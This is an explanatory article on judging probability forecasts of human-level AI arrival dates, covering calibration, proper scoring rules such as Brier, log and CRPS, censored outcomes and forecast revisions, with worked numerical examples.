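# Judging probability forecasts about AI that resolve years later

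## Why forecasts with distant dates are hard to judge

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, or that it will have happened by each of several dates. Researchers, investors and officials now use many such forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), especially about when human-level AI, which many of them call artificial general intelligence (AGI), will arrive. Suppose that in 2026 a forecaster puts the chance of human-level AI at 10% by the end of 2030, 50% by the end of 2042 and 90% by the end of 2080. In 2028, a government adviser has to decide how much weight to give her forecast and what evidence to base that decision on.

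Her own three dates will not help the adviser much. A question resolves when it receives its official answer under rules fixed in advance, and a forecast's horizon is the time from when it is made until that answer. Her horizons are up to roughly 4, 16 and 54 years. If human-level AI has not arrived by 2028, none of the three questions has resolved. If it has, all three have resolved together, and the adviser has learned that something to which she gave a small chance happened, as unlikely things sometimes do.

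### What one outcome can show

Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance that human-level AI will arrive by 2031, a sceptic gives 1%, and someone else gives 30%. If it hasn't arrived by then, all three forecasts will look sensible, though the 30% slightly less so. The outcome can refute outright only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Any probability in between allows for both outcomes, so neither outcome can show that it was right and the neighbouring numbers were wrong.

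Even a single outcome can help compare two forecasters. Suppose one gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and a sceptic gives it 1%. If it doesn't arrive, a neutral observer should move only slightly towards the sceptic, who gave that outcome a probability of 99% against the other forecaster's 90%, a ratio of 0.99/0.90 = 1.1. If it does arrive, the ratio is 0.10/0.01 = 10 in the other forecaster's favour. The outcome they both expected therefore provides almost no information about which of them to believe.

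An event either happens or does not, so Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, explains the difference between 0.6 and 0.9 by counting over many events. About 60 of 100 events given a probability of 0.6 should happen, and about 90 of 100 given 0.9. Calibration is this agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The adviser can check the forecaster's calibration in 2028 if the forecaster also answered questions with short horizons. Here are ten invented questions, with the forecaster's answers beside a colleague's.

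| Question, due by the end of 2027 | Her forecast | Colleague's forecast | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named laboratory releases a new flagship model | 70% | 90% | Yes |
| A model passes 80% on a named mathematics test | 70% | 90% | Yes |
| A named chipmaker reports higher yearly sales | 70% | 90% | Yes |
| A legislature passes a named AI bill | 70% | 20% | No |
| A company opens a data centre of a stated size | 70% | 90% | Yes |
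| Publishers win a named copyright case | 70% | 20% | No |
| A robot finishes a stated household course | 70% | 20% | No |
| A fifth of firms in an official survey report using AI | 70% | 90% | Yes |
| The price of a stated grade of model halves | 70% | 90% | Yes |
| An AI system wins a named programming contest | 70% | 90% | Yes |

If a forecaster gives each of ten events a 70% chance and seven happen, the result matches her forecasts but is only weak evidence that she is well calibrated. Even if the events she puts at 70% really happened only half the time, and independently of one another, seven or more would happen in about 17% of such sets of ten.

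Larger samples are much less likely to mislead. Höltgen calculates a bound for a large set of forecasts whose probabilities are off by an average of 20 percentage points, all in the same direction. At most about a tenth of the possible samples of 200 forecasts would show an average error below 5 points, and for samples of 500 the bound falls to 0.4%. This holds only if the sample is fair, and a few hundred questions about next year are not a fair sample of a set that includes forecasts about 2042.

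### Why calibration is not enough

A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing little about the individual questions. If about 70% of questions of this kind resolve yes, anyone who knew this base rate could have written 70% ten times without reading the questions. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives the example of a person who would look impressively calibrated by forecasting a 50% chance of heads before each toss of a fair coin.

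The colleague did the harder task of giving higher probabilities to the events that happened than to those that did not, an ability known as discrimination. The adviser should prefer his forecasts even though his calibration is, strictly speaking, worse than hers, because everything he put at 90% happened and nothing he put at 20% did.

A single number that takes account of both qualities is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. For a yes-or-no question with stated probability *f* and outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the score in its usual modern form is

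(*f* − *y*)²

and lower is better. A forecast of 70% costs 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Somebody who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. Over the ten questions the forecaster averages (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49)/10 = 0.21, and her colleague (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.04)/10 = 0.019.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to stop weather forecasters from writing down whatever would score well instead of what they thought. Squaring the error does this. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who believes 70% and states 70% expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she states 90% instead, she expects 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and at 100% she expects 0.30. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe, and the Brier score is one of several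 such rules.

The score means little without a baseline for comparison. In Brier's example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another could do no better than forecast the base rate of 30% every time, which would score 0.21. The actual forecasts scored about 0.095. (Brier's printed figures, 0.42 and 0.19, are twice as large because he added the errors for "rain" and "no rain".) The forecaster in the table scored 0.21, which is also what she would have scored by forecasting the base rate every time.

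### Judging the method behind a number

None of this lets us grade "50% by 2042" on its own. Höltgen argues that every probability comes from a prediction method, in which somebody picks out certain features of a situation and turns them into a number. A proper score can express the feeling that 0.6 was a better forecast than 0.4 for an event that happened, but it is useful for comparing people who forecast repeatedly. On his account, good calibration in the past does give some reason to rely on a single new forecast. In the adviser's case, that reason is only as strong as the assumption that the forecaster uses the same method for her 2042 number as for her 2027 numbers, and that the method works equally well for both.

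One-off probabilities are also common outside AI. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) recalls a remark Barack Obama made days after American troops killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan. Obama said the evidence that bin Laden was there had amounted to a "55/45 situation". The outcome does not show that 55% was too low, because the figure described what the president's advisers knew beforehand, and people with other information could have defended other figures.

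Some philosophers of probability argue that a probability must apply to single cases if it means anything. *Probabilities are single-case, or nothing* criticizes the usual view, which holds that a probability has no implications for one coin toss but makes it nearly certain that 10,000 tosses will give close to half heads. "Nearly certain" is itself a probability, and it applies to a single run of 10,000 tosses. A patient deciding on an operation also has to treat the surgeon's figure as applying to their own case. The argument seems right about what probabilities mean and how people use them, but it doesn't make a single forecast easier to judge, because a probability can apply to a single case even when that case isn't enough to test it.

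Forecasts are easier to judge when there are many cases on which two forecasters disagree. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) prove in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that two people who accept the same data, or the same way of sampling data, cannot go on disagreeing substantially about individual probabilities, because they can use their disagreement to show that at least one of their models is wrong and to improve it. If one model gives much higher probabilities than the other across many cases, the frequency of the event in those cases cannot match both. This check is practical for forecasts about patients or loan applicants, but the arrival of human-level AI is a single case, with no agreed population from which to draw more.

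### What a distant date adds

Weather forecasters find out every day how accurate they were. By contrast, nobody has a track record at predicting AGI, because it would be a one-time event and has not occurred. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and staff checked. Having so few outcomes also slows learning, because a forecaster who is consistently a decade too early finds this out only once, ten years after the predicted date.

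Asking more questions helps less than one would hope because the outcomes are related. The forecaster's three dates are effectively one forecast, since if human-level AI comes by 2030, it has also come by 2042 and 2080. A hundred separate questions about AI in medicine, law or programming in 2035 may nearly all depend on whether general progress kept its pace, so somebody who guessed that correctly would look skilled on nearly all of them. Agreement between forecasters has the same problem. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them into the same errors, so ten similar timelines may be much weaker evidence than ten independent opinions.

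Forecasts of "human-level AI" are also hard to judge because the term has many definitions, which Sarma and colleagues collect. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Some surveys ask about machines that outperform people at every task. Other writers require AI to match the best human experts at virtually all cognitive work, or to accelerate economic growth tenfold. A machine could satisfy one definition years before it satisfied another. The date also depends on whether the forecaster means the first such system in a laboratory, its wide use, or its visible effect on the economy. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

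Precise wording solves part of this problem, but it usually makes the target easier to reach, because a forecasting platform has to choose a narrow, concrete test that somebody can check. Sarma and colleagues therefore suspect that the dates on such platforms come out earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. The alternative is panel resolution, in which named people decide later whether the event has happened. Muehlhauser observes that the forecast is then partly about the judges' psychology and whether they will still be willing and able to judge. Even a precise question can become impossible to resolve if the agency that published the relevant figures stops collecting them before the due date.

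Forecasters also have little to lose by being wrong about 2042. Suppose a betting market sells a contract in 2026 that pays $1 if human-level AI has *not* arrived by the end of 2042, and the contract costs 50 cents. A bettor who is certain it won't arrive can turn $100 into $200 by waiting 16 years, but an ordinary investment at 5% a year would turn it into about $218. Unless the market pays interest on stakes, she has no financial reason to correct a price she knows is wrong, so it stays at 50 cents. Sarma and colleagues add that people with money in AI companies may want to move such prices to promote a particular story about AI, which is easier when few others are trading. Reputation is a weaker incentive than money here, because by 2042 the forecaster may have retired and her readers may have forgotten the forecast.

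Decisions about AI have to be made before these forecasts resolve, because preparations for human-level AI are of little use after it has arrived. To show why calibration is useful, Höltgen imagines someone for whom getting wet without an umbrella is three times as bad as carrying one on a dry day. The best rule is to take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 25%. With calibrated forecasts, this rule works well over many days, although it fails on some of them. A government that sets safety rules for AI or plans for mass unemployment does not make enough similar decisions for its mistakes to average out. Höltgen thinks calibration on a handful of grave decisions is too much to hope for, and suggests more caution about risk in such cases.

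Acting on a forecast can also change the outcome. Expectations of early AGI attract money and talent, which may bring the date forward, or provoke regulation, which may push it back. Sarma and colleagues compare this to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling. The semiconductor industry adopted it as a timetable and worked to meet it. If the forecaster's 50% helps start a spending race and human-level AI arrives in 2035, her forecast will have helped cause the event that people use to judge it.

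### What the adviser can examine in 2028

He can start with long-range forecasts from earlier decades whose dates have passed. These are evidence about whether people have managed to forecast ten or twenty years ahead at all, though most are about other subjects and many don't state probabilities. Tournaments with resolved AI questions are closer to his subject. He can use them to check whether particular forecasters, or particular ways of combining their forecasts, were calibrated and discriminating about AI over months or a few years, but he would need a reason to think that this skill extends to forecasts about 2042.

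Surveys of AI researchers collect forecasts from many people who know the technology. If a survey covered nearer milestones, a reader can compare the predicted dates with what happened. If it included two versions of the same question, the reader can see how much the wording affected the answers.

Other tests don't require waiting for the outcome. The adviser can check whether the forecaster's probabilities are consistent. For example, she can't coherently give human-level AI a higher chance of arriving by 2030 than by 2042. He can also track how she changes her probabilities in response to news, or ask other forecasters to assess her reasoning. Failing such a test counts against her, but she could pass them all and still be wrong about the date, since consistent probabilities can bear little relation to what actually happens.

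Finally, some forecasters publish not only a date but also what they expect AI systems to be able to do, or companies to spend, in each year before it. By 2028 the adviser can check the predictions for the years that have passed. How much the results tell him about 2042 depends on how closely the early steps are tied to the last one, and people usually disagree most about that link.

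## Theory: scoring probabilities and arrival dates

By 2028 the adviser can score the forecaster's short-range answers, but he will learn little from the scores if she had a reason to misreport her beliefs. Under a proper scoring rule, she can't lower her expected penalty by reporting a probability she doesn't believe, and under a strictly proper one, doing so raises it. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) extends this definition from yes-or-no questions to forecasts of any quantity, including dates.

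### Squared and absolute errors

For the Brier score the proof takes three lines. If the forecaster believes *p* and states *f*, her expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*²

= *f*² − 2*pf* + *p*

= (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Her forecast *f* does not affect *p*(1 − *p*). The other term is zero when *f* = *p* and positive otherwise, so she does best by stating *p*.

The absolute difference between forecast and outcome isn't a proper score, because a forecaster can lower her expected penalty by reporting a probability she doesn't believe. If she believes *p* and reports *f*, her expected penalty is *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*f* = *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*f*. This is linear in *f*, so she minimizes it by reporting 0% when *p* is below 50% and 100% when *p* is above 50%, even if she believes only 51%. For example, a forecaster who gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 expects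 a penalty of 0.18 if she reports 10%, but only 0.10 if she reports 0%.

Gneiting and Raftery show how much an improper score can distort forecasts, using 16,015 two-day forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest of North America. The forecasts were overconfident, with typical errors about one and a half times as large as the spread of the predictions. They multiplied the spread by various factors to find the one with the best average score. Under four proper scores, the best factor was between 1.6 and 2.4, which widens the forecasts. Under the improper linear score, which for a yes-or-no question amounts to the absolute difference, the best factor was 0.05, which would have narrowed the already overconfident forecasts to near certainty.

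Newspapers often just count how many predictions came true. One version of this counts how often a forecast falls on the wrong side of 50%. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) lists this score as proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% gets the same score by writing 45%.

### Small probabilities and the logarithmic score

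The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is −ln *f* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *f*) if it does not.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Log, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
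| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite | 0 | 0 |

When an event happens, a 1% forecast receives a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.61 under the log score. These penalties are on different scales, so comparing each with the penalties for nearby forecasts is more informative than comparing them with each other. The penalty for a 1% forecast is about a fifth larger than for a 10% forecast under the Brier score, and twice as large under the log score. Lowering the forecast from 1% to 0.1% would hardly change the Brier penalty but would add another 2.3 to the log penalty.

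The choice of scoring rule affects how carefully people think about small probabilities. If someone believes 1% but carelessly writes 0.1%, their expected Brier penalty rises by less than 1%, while their expected log penalty rises by about a quarter.

The choice between the two scores depends on which decisions the forecasts are for. Gneiting and Raftery explain that a proper score for yes-or-no questions is equivalent to a weighted collection of decisions like the one about the umbrella, each with its own threshold for taking precautions. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives a threshold *q* a weight of 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. An official who would act on a 1% chance of catastrophe therefore has good reason to prefer the log score.

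The log score's drawback is the infinite penalty shown in the table. A single forecast of 0% for an event that happens makes a forecaster's average infinitely bad, however good their other forecasts are. The forecasting website Metaculus uses rescaled log scores and avoids this problem by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, according to its *Scores FAQ*.

### Murphy's decomposition

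An average score mixes the difficulty of the questions with the quality of the answers. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate them for the Brier score. Put all questions with the same stated probability into one group and note how often the event happened in each group. Then

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its observed frequency. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the base rate over all questions. Both averages weight each group by its size. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, which the forecaster cannot influence.

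In the earlier example, seven of the ten invented questions about 2027 resolved yes. The forecaster said 70% every time, and her colleague said 90% for the seven events that happened and 20% for the three that didn't. A newcomer gave 90% to five of the events, four of which happened, and 40% to the other five, three of which happened. His miscalibration is ½ × (0.8 − 0.9)² + ½ × (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.025, and his discrimination is ½ × (0.8 − 0.7)² + ½ × (0.6 − 0.7)² = 0.010.

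| | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Colleague | 0.019 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.019 |
| Newcomer | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.21 | 0.225 |

The newcomer has the worst score of the three, but the events he put at 90% happened more often than those he put at 40%. His answers therefore contain some information about which events would happen, unlike the forecaster's.

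Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, interprets miscalibration as the amount by which the score would improve if someone replaced each stated probability with the frequency observed in its group. Reading the newcomer's 90% as 80% and his 40% as 60% would lower his score to 0.20, slightly better than the forecaster's. A reader can correct anyone's forecasts this way, but Zhu and Ebert point out in notes on checking weather forecasts that no such correction can improve discrimination. The adviser should therefore worry less about a forecaster who is always somewhat too confident than about one whose numbers never vary with the question.

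The grouping can mislead when there are few forecasts. If the newcomer had written ten different probabilities, each group would contain one question, and its observed frequency would be 0% or 100%. He would then get a perfect score for discrimination even if he had picked the numbers at random. Analysts usually respond by pooling nearby probabilities, but Dimitriadis and colleagues found that rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, gave very different calibration plots depending on whether they used 9, 10 or 11 pools. They propose removing the analyst's choice of pools by merging neighbouring forecasts only where a higher stated probability went with a lower observed frequency, and continuing until the frequencies never fall as the stated probabilities rise.

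Because uncertainty depends only on the questions, a forecaster who answers easy ones will have a low average score. Gneiting and Raftery recommend comparing forecasters directly only on exactly the same set of questions. When the sets differ, a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 can protect her average by skipping every question whose true probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021, *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*). "Human-level AI by 2042" has an expected penalty of about 0.25 for anyone who puts it near 50%, so forecasters with the best averages have a motive to skip it.

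Weather forecasters often try to correct for difficulty by rescaling the average score so that always stating the base rate scores 0 and perfect forecasts score 1. On this scale, the colleague gets 0.91 and the newcomer −0.07. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such rescaled scores are generally improper even when the original score is proper, though for the Brier score the gain from dishonesty becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

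### From yes-or-no questions to dates

A full forecast of an arrival date is a curve. Write *F*(*t*) for the probability that the event will have happened by date *t*. The forecaster's curve passes through 10% at the end of 2030, 50% at the end of 2042 and 90% at the end of 2080. Once the event has happened, at date *T*, every date on the curve becomes a yes-or-no question with a known answer. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores of all these questions:

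CRPS = ∫ *F*(*t*)² d*t* over dates before *T* + ∫ (1 − *F*(*t*))² d*t* over dates after *T*

The score is measured in years, and lower is better. Someone who is certain of one date scores the number of years by which they miss. Suppose one person says in 2026 that human-level AI will certainly arrive at the end of 2036, while another spreads the probability evenly over the 20 years from 2027 to 2046. If it arrives at the end of 2042, the first person scores 6 years and the second 3.5. If it arrives exactly at the end of 2036, the first scores 0 and the second 1.7.

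The log score for a date depends only on the probability density at the exact date of arrival. A forecaster who put all their probability on 2041 gets no credit for being close if the event comes in 2042. Some statisticians defend this, and Gneiting and Raftery quote one who held that only the probability near the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions. Meteorologists have preferred scores that reward near misses. Such scores seem right for AI timelines too, since few plans would succeed if the event came in 2041 but fail if it came in 2042.

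The CRPS penalty can be infinite for events that may never happen. If a forecaster gives "never" a 10% chance, then 1 − *F*(*t*) never falls below 0.1. If the event does happen, every later year adds at least 0.01 to her penalty. An organiser therefore has to fix a last date or give distant years less weight. Gneiting and Raftery's general form of the score allows such weights and remains proper.

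Forecasters often publish only an interval. For an 80% interval, Gneiting and Raftery give a proper score equal to its width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, with lower scores being better. The forecaster's interval, from the end of 2030 to the end of 2080, scores 50 if the event falls inside. A rival's interval from 2028 to 2040 scores only 12 if the event falls inside, but 112 if the event comes in 2050. Checking whether such dates are calibrated would take many questions. Under the definition in *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025), events should arrive by their stated 10% date one time in ten.

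### When nothing has happened yet

All of these scores need an arrival date, and there may not be one yet in 2028. Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive at the end of a study. They know only that the survival time is longer than the follow-up, and they call such data right-censored. A forecast of human-level AI is censored if the event has not happened by the check date *c*, when the forecast is scored.

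Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, solve the problem by cutting the forecast off where the observation stops. All the probability that a forecaster gave to dates after *c* goes into a single outcome, "later than *c*", and an ordinary proper score then applies. The log score is still minus the logarithm of the density if the event arrived before *c*. If nothing has happened by *c*, it is

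−ln(1 − *F*(*c*))

The CRPS, in the same situation, adds up *F*(*t*)² from the start to *c* and stops there.

In *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) showed that a version of the CRPS for censored data is not proper, although Avati and colleagues, who proposed it in 2020, had claimed that it was. If the event has happened by the check date *c*, this version penalizes a forecaster for doubting that it would happen by dates after *c*. If the event hasn't happened by *c*, there is no penalty for having been confident about those later dates. With a fixed check date, she therefore does best to claim that the event is certain to happen by *c*. In an example they constructed, the true distribution scored 3.9 and a false one 1.6, where lower is better. They also proved that the censored log score is proper, provided that the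 check date is independent of the arrival date given the known characteristics of each case.

Another mistake is to use the forecast being scored to fill in its missing outcomes. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (Yanagisawa, 2023) extended four standard scores to censored data. According to Jonkers and colleagues, some of these extensions need weights from the true distribution of arrival dates, which nobody knows in practice. When they took the weights from each forecast being tested, several of the scores ranked the true distribution second out of five, and in one simulation some ranked it last. Their own scores, whose adjustment for censoring doesn't depend on the forecast, ranked it first every time.

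Suppose A gives a 30% chance of arrival by *c* and B gives 5%. If nothing has happened by *c*, A's log penalty is −ln 0.70 = 0.36 and B's is −ln 0.95 = 0.05. Gneiting and Raftery note that the difference between two log scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the probabilities the two forecasters gave to what happened. Here the ratio is 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36 to 1 in B's favour, so an observer who started evenly divided between them should put 58% on B. If the event does arrive by *c*, the ratio is 0.30/0.05, or 6 to 1 in A's favour, and the same observer should put 86% on A.

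A short timeline can therefore remain credible after many years without arrival. If A keeps giving 30% to arrival in each further period of the same length and B keeps giving 5%, it takes six periods without arrival to favour B about as strongly as a single arrival would favour A. With five-year periods, that is thirty years. Non-arrival becomes strong evidence only against people who put most of their probability on dates that have passed. If 2035 ends without arrival, the evidence will favour a sceptic who gave 10% to arrival by then over someone who gave 95%, by a ratio of 0.90/0.05, or 18 to 1.

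Ranking timeline forecasts before the predicted event has arrived can mislead. At every check date until then, the best score goes to whoever gave the lowest probability of arrival by that date, and a forecaster who gave 0% has a perfect score. If human-level AI has not arrived by 2028, a ranking made that year will list forecasters from most to least sceptical, and that order could reverse on the day human-level AI arrives.

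The score also doesn't depend on the forecast for dates after the check. Two forecasters who agree about every date up to 2028 will have identical scores in 2028, even if one gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2032 and the other gives 50% by 2070. Jonkers and colleagues show that no scoring rule can separate such forecasts using only data from before the cut-off. Their medical example is a study with two years of follow-up, in which any figure for five-year risk relies on extrapolation. Similarly, if a forecaster gives, say, a 4% chance of arrival by the end of 2028 and 50% by 2042, a yes-or-no check at the end of 2028 can score only the 4%.

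### Forecasts with conditions

Many AI timelines come with a condition such as "if there is no deliberate slowdown". An organiser can score such a forecast in the usual way if the condition holds and void it if the condition fails. The scoring rule stays proper because the forecaster's probability affects her penalty only when the condition holds, so her best answer is the probability of arrival given that condition. But if governments slow AI development in 2030, her forecast may never get a score. And unless the organiser defined a slowdown in advance, a forecaster whose predicted date has passed can claim that any regulation counts as one.

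Even with a clear definition, the score may not measure what readers want to know. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Without intervention, human-level AI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Governments find fast progress alarming, so they intervene in 80% of the fast cases and only 10% of the slow ones. If nobody ever intervened, the chance of arrival by 2035 would be 35%. But progress is slow in most of the cases where governments happen not to intervene, so the chance across those cases is only 19%. A proper score on a question conditional on no intervention therefore rewards a forecaster for saying 19%, even though a minister who wants to know what would happen if her government held back needs the 35% figure.

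When a slowdown voids a forecast, the organiser might still score the years before it by treating the day of the slowdown as a check date. An ordinary check date, such as the end of 2028, does not depend on AI progress, but fast progress may itself cause a slowdown. The cases cut short would then be mostly those in which AI was about to arrive, and counting them as ordinary non-arrivals would favour long timelines. Jonkers and colleagues face a similar problem with forecasts of kidney injury in intensive care, where observation ends when a patient leaves or dies, and an unmeasured factor such as the severity of the illness may affect both the injury and the exit. They note that the size of the resulting bias generally cannot be determined from the observed data alone.

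It is better to ask the forecaster for the probability of a slowdown, and for the probability of arrival with and without one. Suppose she gives a slowdown a 20% chance, and gives arrival by 2035 a 50% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. Her overall probability of arrival by 2035 is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%, and the organiser can score her whatever governments do. If there is a slowdown and no arrival by 2035, her log penalty is −ln 0.2 − ln 0.9 = 1.71, 1.61 of which comes from giving the slowdown only a 20% chance.

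### Forecasts revised before resolution

A forecaster may revise her answer hundreds of times on a question about 2042 that opens in 2026, and scoring only her last forecast is misleading. If she says 50% for fifteen years and 98% in the final year, and the event happens, her Brier score at the close will be 0.0004, although her earlier forecasts were no help for planning ahead. Averaged over the sixteen years, her score is 0.23. Metaculus averages each forecaster's scores over the lifetime of a question. According to a comment on the forum post *exploring metaculus community predictions*, the site's average Brier score in March 2023 was 0.126 when scored over all times, and scoring at resolution produces a lower figure.

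The choice can matter in the other direction for AI. In a forum discussion of Metaculus' record, Muehlbacher said that many of its AI questions had closed to new forecasts more than a year before they resolved. Scores at closing time then rate fairly old forecasts, so it is unfair to compare them with scores on questions that stayed open to the end. An average also hides this, because it mixes forecasts made ten years ahead with those made ten days ahead. The adviser would learn more from separate scores for each horizon.

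Averaging over time can also make a proper score improper. Suppose a forecaster has to give the probability that an event will happen within two years. She believes there is a 20% chance that it happens in the first year, 20% in the second and 60% that it doesn't happen in either, so her honest opening forecast is 40%. She makes one forecast each year, and the organiser averages her Brier scores over the years in which the question is open. If the event happens in the first year, the question closes and her opening forecast makes up the whole average. Otherwise it makes up half. The "yes" outcomes then have a weight of 0.2 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.3 and the "no" outcome has a weight of 0.6 × ½ = 0.3, so the opening forecast with the lowest expected penalty is 50%. If the organiser adds up the yearly scores instead of averaging them, her best opening forecast is 40% again.

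Real platforms have had such flaws. Sempere and Lawsen reported in 2021 that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, was not proper. In some situations, forecasters whose beliefs were correct could improve their expected score by entering a probability much higher than they believed. Sempere and Lawsen called the effect large and noted that the company behind the site recruited its superforecasters, whom it presents as its best, from the top 2% of participants.

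The log score allows a tidier treatment of arrival dates. Gneiting and Raftery describe Dawid's 1984 result that the log score for a whole sequence of observations is the sum of the scores for predicting each observation from everything known before it. Each January, a forecaster could state the chance that human-level AI will arrive in the coming year if it hasn't already. If she says 2%, 3% and 5% in successive years and it doesn't arrive, her total penalty is −ln 0.98 − ln 0.97 − ln 0.95 = 0.10. Each revision counts once and she has no reason to exaggerate, but the total measures only her one-year forecasts.

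## Theory: calibration guarantees against an adversary

Scores measure forecasts after the outcomes are known. Mathematicians have also found forecasting methods that are certain in advance to end up calibrated whatever happens, even if the forecaster knows nothing about the subject. Such a guarantee seems relevant to the adviser because nobody knows what process will settle questions about AI. But since calibration can be achieved without knowledge, a good calibration record does not by itself show that a forecaster understands AI.

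### The repeated game

Calibration guarantees are meant to hold for every process that could generate the outcomes, so the theory assumes the worst case, in which an adversary picks outcomes to make the forecaster look bad. *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard game, which lasts *T* rounds. In each round, the forecaster states the probability of an event and the adversary decides whether it happens, with neither seeing the other's choice beforehand. An adaptive adversary can react to earlier forecasts, while an oblivious one cannot, which is equivalent to fixing every outcome before the first round.

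For each probability *p* that she used, let *n*(*p*) be the number of rounds in which she stated it, and *m*(*p*) the number of those rounds in which the event happened. Her calibration error is

Σ |*m*(*p*) − *p* × *n*(*p*)|

added up over all the values of *p* she used. Dividing by *T* gives an average error between 0 and 1. In the earlier example with ten invented questions, the forecaster said 70% every time and seven events happened, so her error is |7 − 7| = 0. Her colleague said 90% for the seven events that happened and 20% for the three that didn't. His error is |7 − 6.3| + |0 − 0.6| = 1.3, or 0.13 on average.

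### From overall averages to single forecasts

Suppose dry and rainy days alternate forever, so the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, where 1 means rain. Here are four ways to forecast them.

| Forecasts of rain for days 1, 2, 3, 4 | Average forecast | Average calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0%, 100%, 0%, 100% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10%, 90%, 10%, 90% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
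| 100%, 0%, 100%, 0% | 50% | 1 | 1 |

The weakest claim about a set of forecasts is that they are right on average overall. This holds for all four rows, since the forecasts average 50% and it rains on half the days, even though the forecaster in the last row is wrong every day. Calibration is a stronger claim because the observed frequency must match the stated probability for each probability the forecaster uses. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, use the first two rows to show that two perfectly calibrated forecasters can have very different Brier scores. The third row is not calibrated, but Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, point out that in some sense it conveys more information than "always 50%".

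Multicalibration, which is stronger still, requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many groups of cases. Dagan and colleagues mention its use as a fairness standard, under which an algorithm's predictions should be calibrated for every ethnic group. If dry and rainy days alternate, "always 50%" fails this requirement when odd and even days count as separate groups. But someone has to choose the right groups. In an example from Foster and Vohra, the weather repeats a cycle of two dry days and two rainy days. "Always 50%" is then calibrated on both odd and even days, and only a tester who looks at the days following two dry ones discovers that it always rains on them.

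The strongest claim is pointwise correctness, which requires each forecast to equal the true probability given the information available. If an event happens every other day, that probability is 0% or 100% for anyone who has seen the first few days. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, because the event happens on half the days, but each forecast is wrong by 50 percentage points.

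The guarantees in this section concern averages over many rounds, so they don't establish whether a single forecast, such as "50% by 2042", is correct. Most of them also hold only on average over the forecaster's own random choices, so she can do worse than the guarantee if those choices are unlucky.

### What a coherent forecaster expects

The modern theory starts with a theorem about what forecasters believe about their own forecasts, from Dawid's 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. Each day, a forecaster gives the probability of an event the next day, and she learns the outcome before she forecasts again. She is coherent, meaning that her probabilities obey the laws of probability, so nobody can offer her a set of bets at her own odds on which she is certain to lose. A tester selects any days he likes, as long as he decides about each day before its outcome is known. To test her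 30% forecasts, for instance, he selects the days on which her forecast was close to 30%.

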